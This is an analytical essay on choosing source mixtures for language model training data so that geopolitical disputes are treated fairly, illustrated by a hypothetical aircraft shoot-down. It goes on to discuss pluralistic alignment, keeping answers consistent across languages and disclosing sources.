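No mixture of sources is acceptable to everyone, but some are easier to defend than others. A developer could keep the web's existing proportions, weight sources by population, weight countries equally, give both sides of a dispute equal space, prefer independent or accurate outlets, or follow Wikipedia's rule of representing views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. These methods all seem fair, but they can produce training text that favours different sides of the same dispute.

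### One dispute under seven rules

Suppose a training corpus contains 200 equal units of text about the aircraft that country A shot down near its border with B. A's outlets wrote 80 units, B's wrote 10, and outlets in other countries wrote 110. Stances run from −1 (A was entirely at fault) to +1 (A was entirely justified). A's text averages +0.8, B's −0.6 and the other countries' −0.1. If the developer keeps the natural shares, then

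average stance = (80 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.6 − 110 × 0.1) ÷ 200 = 47 ÷ 200 ≈ +0.24

Applying the other rules requires a few more invented facts. A's language has 40 million speakers, B's has 10 million, and the languages of the 18 other countries have 450 million. Text from each of those 18 countries averages −0.1. A's government controls the outlets that wrote 72 of A's 80 units, while the 8 independent units average only +0.2.

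| Rule | Average stance | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | +0.24 | A |
| Weight by speakers | −0.04 | B |
| Weight all 20 countries equally | −0.08 | B |
| Weight A, B and the rest of the world equally | +0.03 | A |
| Weight A and B equally and ignore everyone else | +0.10 | A |
| Natural shares without A's controlled outlets | −0.12 | B |
| Weight A and B equally, without A's controlled outlets | −0.20 | B |

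Even with equal weighting, the result depends on how the sources are grouped. The average favours A if the rest of the world counts as one group, and B if it counts as 18 countries.

These figures describe the text, not the model's answers, which also depend on the query language and post-training. Zero is also the wrong target, because if A knew that the plane was lost and fired without warning, an accurate set of articles would average well below zero.

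### What each rule has going for it

A developer who keeps each source's natural share of the crawl doesn't have to judge anyone's politics, and anyone with the same crawl can check the result. But a crawl reflects who puts free text online, not how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. An independent outlet that blocks crawlers, as many in the audit by Li and colleagues apparently did, ends up with a smaller share even if it publishes as much as before.

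Under natural shares, a source can also gain influence simply by publishing more. If A's outlets doubled their output at the same stance, the average in the example would rise from +0.24 to +0.40. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) quotes a warning from the *Nature* paper that political actors may now have a further reason to shape what is freely available online.

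Weighting languages by their number of speakers treats people as equals, which the web's own proportions don't, but most speakers of a language don't write its news. Serbia's state outlets have 991,000 pages in languages other than English, or about one for every seven Serbians. A developer who counted speakers might give these pages less weight, but they would all still come from state-controlled outlets. State media also supply 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2, so part of any extra weight given to Turkmen speakers goes to whichever governments run those outlets. Counting speakers also favours populous countries in disputes with small neighbours.

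Weighting states equally removes that advantage. Each member of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size, and many newly independent countries made a similar appeal to equality in the dispute over the world information order. But Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, then gets as much weight as India. A worse problem for foreign affairs is that someone has to list the states. A developer who decides whether Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine are on the list takes a side in three of the disputes the rule was supposed to handle fairly.

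A developer could represent both sides of a dispute equally, just as a court hears both parties to a case however rich or numerous they are. This rule suits the shoot-down well, but it is hard to apply to a corpus. With 53 Russian articles in English for every Ukrainian one, as in Li and colleagues' comparison, the developer would have to include each Ukrainian article 53 times or discard 98% of the Russian ones. Even that wouldn't balance most topics. Of the 1,476 English topics in the study, only 92 had at least ten statements from each side before the invasion of February 2022, and only 55 had that many afterwards.

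Recognising each side's text is the easier part. Li and colleagues had a program choose from 19 yes-or-no questions to guess whether an English article about Crimea was Russian or Ukrainian. For 93.9% of the articles, the program used the question of whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia. A developer could use such questions to sort text by the position it takes instead of its country of origin.

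Equal weight can also mislead. If B's account of the shoot-down is true and A's is invented, giving each account half of the text makes a lie look like a respectable opinion. Whoever sets the weights must also decide who the parties are. Six governments claim the Spratly Islands, and the Crimean Tatars have a stake in Crimea but no state. Finally, the same mixture has to serve many disputes. A Russian article may bear on Russia's quarrels with Ukraine, Georgia and Japan, each of which calls for different weights.

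The argument for preferring independent outlets is that their reporters can publish what embarrasses their own government. If country A fired without warning, its independent papers might report it, while its controlled ones almost certainly wouldn't. But an independent press can still be one-sided about a foreign enemy, especially when the country's politicians agree with each other.

The labels are also spread unevenly across the world. In Li and colleagues' collection, all the English pages from Australian, British and Canadian state media come from outlets labelled independent, while all those from South African, Singaporean and Egyptian state media come from outlets labelled controlled. Yet South Africa is in the second-best group of the World Press Freedom Index that Waight and colleagues used. A developer who dropped every outlet labelled controlled would have less text from Africa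 and Asia, and would lose South Africa's state media along with Egypt's.

Accuracy is a different test from independence, because a controlled outlet can correctly report a death toll that an independent one gets wrong. A developer can remove false articles without asking who owns the newspaper, but this does little about omission. Suppose fact-checkers find false claims in 10 of A's 80 units, and those 10 average +1.0. Removing them lowers the overall average only from +0.24 to +0.19. The other 70 units can truthfully report three radio warnings without mentioning the fog.

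### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's due weight policy requires editors to represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. This avoids several of the problems above. A ministry can't give its view more weight by printing more copies, a view doesn't gain weight because it comes from a more populous country, and a false claim doesn't get half the article because a government supports it.

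Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that settles this question in advance has already taken a side. In his January 2002 draft of the policy, Sanger told editors to represent all sides fairly and not to imply that any of them was correct.

The objection is a good one, and it applies to the shoot-down. If the list of reliable sources includes A's 8 independent units, B's 10 and the other countries' 110, due weight gives roughly the −0.12 in the table. A's government would call that list rigged. But Sanger's version requires a list too. He accepts that Wikipedia can't represent every view, since "there are many cranks in the world", so his editors would also have to leave out some views, though fewer.

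Sanger adds that text can be neutral within one range of opinions but not another. An article in an American encyclopedia of politics may take a right to own guns for granted while weighing its limits, but the same article would look biased in a British one. Likewise, an article that is fair to every party in A's parliament may be unfair to B.

Wikipedia's language editions already face this problem. The University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation set up a working group in March 2025 to standardise the neutrality policies of all 342 versions. Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, explains that many smaller editions had no written policy or linked to another edition's, often the long English one. The group proposed a short text that these editions could easily translate.

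One editor replied that consensus on Wikipedia often amounts to a vote, that the result differs between editions, and that a global policy won't change this. A shared rule can still help, because it gives editors in every language the same grounds for complaint. But if editors read different sources in A's language than in B's, they can follow the rule honestly and still write different articles.

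### The argument that no mixture is neutral

These objections have a common pattern, which one can write out as an argument:

1. Every training corpus has some mixture, including one that the developer left as the crawler found it.
2. To justify one mixture over another, the developer needs a standard, such as equality between speakers or between states.
3. People contest every such standard.
4. A mixture that rests on a contested standard is not neutral between the people who contest it.
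5. So no mixture is neutral.

The first premise is plainly true, and the second is hard to reject. Even a developer who drew lots between mixtures to avoid choosing a standard would have to decide which mixtures to include.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) supports the rest of the argument with points from political philosophy. Neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance, and the midpoint between two positions is also a position. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger, so a model that refuses to discuss the shoot-down leaves A's much louder account unanswered. Buyl and colleagues go further and treat neutrality as an idea that each culture defines for itself, so they compared models with each other rather than with a supposedly neutral standard.

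"Neutral" can mean several things, though. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and argued that nobody could achieve all three together. A developer who keeps natural shares to raise test scores may be neutral in aim, with no wish to help A or B, but the corpus in the example still favours A by 0.24. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible for any serious institution, because institutions always change which views flourish. If the conclusion means only that every mixture helps somebody, it is true but not very informative.

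Even if no mixture is perfectly impartial, some may be more partial than others, just as a jury that includes the defendant's brother is more partial than one that doesn't. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they look for ways to approximate neutrality.

### Are some standards less contested than others?

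The third premise is the weakest. People contest every standard, but not to the same extent or for equally good reasons. Accuracy about checkable facts is the standard that both sides of a dispute are most likely to accept. When A's ministry announces that its air force sent three radio warnings, it is appealing to the facts. If the announcement is a lie, the ministry has broken the standard without rejecting it. Very few governments say openly that the truth of their reports doesn't matter, whereas many people sincerely reject giving every state, or every speaker, equal weight.

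This reply works only for a limited set of questions. Radar records and weather logs can show how far the aircraft had flown past the border and whether there was fog, but not whether eleven kilometres justified opening fire. A's military may also hold the records, and it can refuse to release them. Even when people agree on the facts, they may choose different words for them, such as "rejoined" or "annexed" for Crimea. So accuracy is a good reason to remove some articles, but it doesn't determine how much weight a developer should give the rest.

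Another standard with broad appeal is to count copies of the same report once. Fifty newspapers provide more evidence than one if each sent a reporter to the crash site, but not if they all had to print the same ministry script. The developer can apply this standard without deciding which governments are trustworthy, because it only requires identifying which articles are copies. Suppose 60 of A's 80 units, with an average stance of +0.9, are reprints of the same 3 units of ministry text. Counting that text once leaves A with 23 units and lowers the corpus average from +0.24 to −0.03.

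Copied text has to be counted once whichever country it comes from. Newspapers in many countries reprint reports from Reuters or Agence France-Presse. If 50 of the other countries' 110 units were copies of 5 units of agency text with the same average stance, counting those once as well would bring the corpus's average stance to almost exactly zero. That result comes from the numbers chosen for this example and does not show that the mixture is fair. Reprinting an agency report also adds a little evidence, but only if the editor was free to reject it. The standard therefore still requires some judgements about editorial control, though fewer than a list of approved outlets would.

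### Answers that set out the rival positions

A developer might do better to make the model's answers fair than to look for a fair mix of sources. Users read the answers, and each answer has to be fair only about the dispute in the question, whereas a single corpus would have to be fair about thousands.

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to make a model serve people with different values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with training every model towards a "Silicon Valley default". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three forms:

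- Overton pluralism, in which the model gives all the reasonable answers (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable)
- steerable pluralism, in which the model faithfully takes a particular perspective on request
- distributional pluralism, in which the model's answers vary in the same proportions as the opinions of a chosen population

If a user asked whether A was justified, an Overton-pluralistic model would present both A's case and B's. A steerable model would explain how people in B see the event if the user asked for that. A distributional model would say A was justified in 60% of conversations if 60% of the chosen population thought so. This seems a poor way to inform users, because each would see only one answer.

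The same problem arises in every form except the steerable one. To match a population, the developer must choose between A's, B's and the world's, which is the problem with weighting by speakers. To give all the reasonable answers, the developer must decide what is reasonable, which is close to Sanger's complaint about reliable sources. The stakes are lower here, however, because a reader who sees both cases can still judge between them, and giving one case too little space does less harm than leaving it out.

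Developers can use feedback on answers to train a single small model to present several perspectives, according to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). An earlier method needed several models trained for different communities and another to merge their answers.

It is difficult to teach a model when to stop presenting several viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues put questions on American politics to four models from 2024 and 2025. On questions of political opinion, where the researchers wanted several viewpoints, GPT-4o gave them in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8%. On questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. A language model labelled the answers, and a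 small check by two people reached only 75% agreement, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the difference between GPT-4o and R1 is far too large to come from labelling errors alone, and Claude's results show how easily a model can present several viewpoints on questions that don't call for them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, tries to draw this line. The October 2025 version says the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each significant position and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". The rules also treat refusing to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself, and cite an evasive answer about Tiananmen Square as an example of what not to do.

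What people accept can differ from what the evidence supports, though. Nearly everyone in A may accept that the crew ignored three warnings, even if no recording of a warning exists. It is unclear from the rules whether acceptance or evidence should count for more, or whose acceptance matters. Evidence is clearly the better guide on questions of fact, but a developer still has to decide whose opinion counts on whether A was entitled to fire.

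Even with better answers, the corpus still matters, because a model can't present B's case unless it has learned it from training or retrieval. In Li and colleagues' collection of English articles, many subjects appear only in Russian outlets, so a model told to give both sides of those subjects would have no Ukrainian material from that collection to use. The model needs coverage of both sides, but not in equal shares. B's 10 units, 5% of the text in the example, may be enough if they include the fog, the training flight and B's legal argument. Coverage is a more practical goal for a corpus than balance because a developer can check whether each side's main arguments appear without first deciding how much weight each deserves.

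### The same answer in every language

Fisher and colleagues use the term "uniform neutrality" to mean that a model gives the same answer no matter who asks. A model that was uniformly neutral across languages would answer a question about the shoot-down the same way in A's language as in B's. This is appealing because the number of people who died in an air strike doesn't depend on whether someone asks in Hebrew or Arabic.

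OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) covers versions of ChatGPT for particular countries, such as a pilot for students in Estonia. Localisation may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT is legally required to leave something out, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

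That commitment is useful, although tone and substance are hard to separate when a single word such as "annexed" can carry a stance. It also covers only deliberate changes, while the differences that Waight and colleagues found between languages probably arose unintentionally.

The main worry about uniform answers is that they would spread one country's view to everybody. A model that repeated the +0.24 of natural shares in every language would be consistent, but people in B would read A's side in their own language. Governments that complained in the 1970s about a few Western news agencies could make the same complaint about a few American chatbots. They would have more reason to complain now, because newspaper editors could rewrite an agency report before it was published, and no editor reviews a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

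Experiments on cultural knowledge suggest that the worry is realistic. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that existing methods for making a model's languages agree improve the transfer of general knowledge but consistently reduce the model's ability to give locally appropriate answers. The local knowledge was mostly still in the model. Adjusting the model's internal activity, at different layers for general and local knowledge, recovered part of the lost ability. The study didn't test stances on foreign affairs, so it is only indirect evidence about border disputes.

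Uniformity is also plainly wrong for some facts, since a model that gives the American vaccination schedule in every language will often be wrong. A sensible policy would keep checkable facts about events the same in every language, let local information vary, and describe the same rival positions on contested judgements. The answer in B's language could explain A's reasons at greater length, because B's readers have probably heard less about them, as long as it didn't change who said what.

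### Telling users where an answer comes from

Newspaper readers can see which newspaper they are reading. Hendrix stresses the *Nature* paper's concern that a language model "severs information and opinion from their source", so that a ministry's claim reaches the user in an assistant's neutral voice. Disclosing a model's sources would restore some of that lost information, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on the right mixture.

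Labeling sources is practical when the model searches the web. When a chatbot cites Xinhua, for example, labeling the agency as controlled by the Chinese state would give the user a reason for doubt. Labeling is much harder for what a model learned in training, because an answer may draw on thousands of pages and no current method can reliably identify them.

For that case, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings, its training data and the people who gave feedback on its answers, with separate labels for different countries and languages. A label could report, for instance, how the model's answers about A and B differ between their languages. But the researchers also cite evidence that biased models influence even people who know about the bias, so a label alone is weak protection.

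Disclosure matters more if users can choose between models with different slants. Buyl and colleagues favour such variety and draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let opposing views compete openly rather than suppress the conflict. They warn that governments could abuse a legal duty of neutrality to control what models say. They want regulators to require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating. They also suggest that governments may want to support domestic models, especially for languages with little text.

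Having a variety of models helps only people who use more than one. Fisher and colleagues note that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so most people in A might choose A's model and get the same views they read in A's newspapers. A home-grown model may also repeat its government's line, as Yandex's Alice reportedly does when asked in Russian about the war in Ukraine.

A developer could test whether answers are fair without deciding which mixture of sources is fair. People from A and B would read the same answer about the shoot-down, each in their own language, and judge whether it states their side's case as they would. Fact-checkers would separately check the distances, warnings and weather. An answer could pass even if neither group liked the other side's half of it. The test would fail where one side rejects the facts. If readers in A refused to accept any answer that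 mentioned fog, for example, the developer would have to rely on the weather log.
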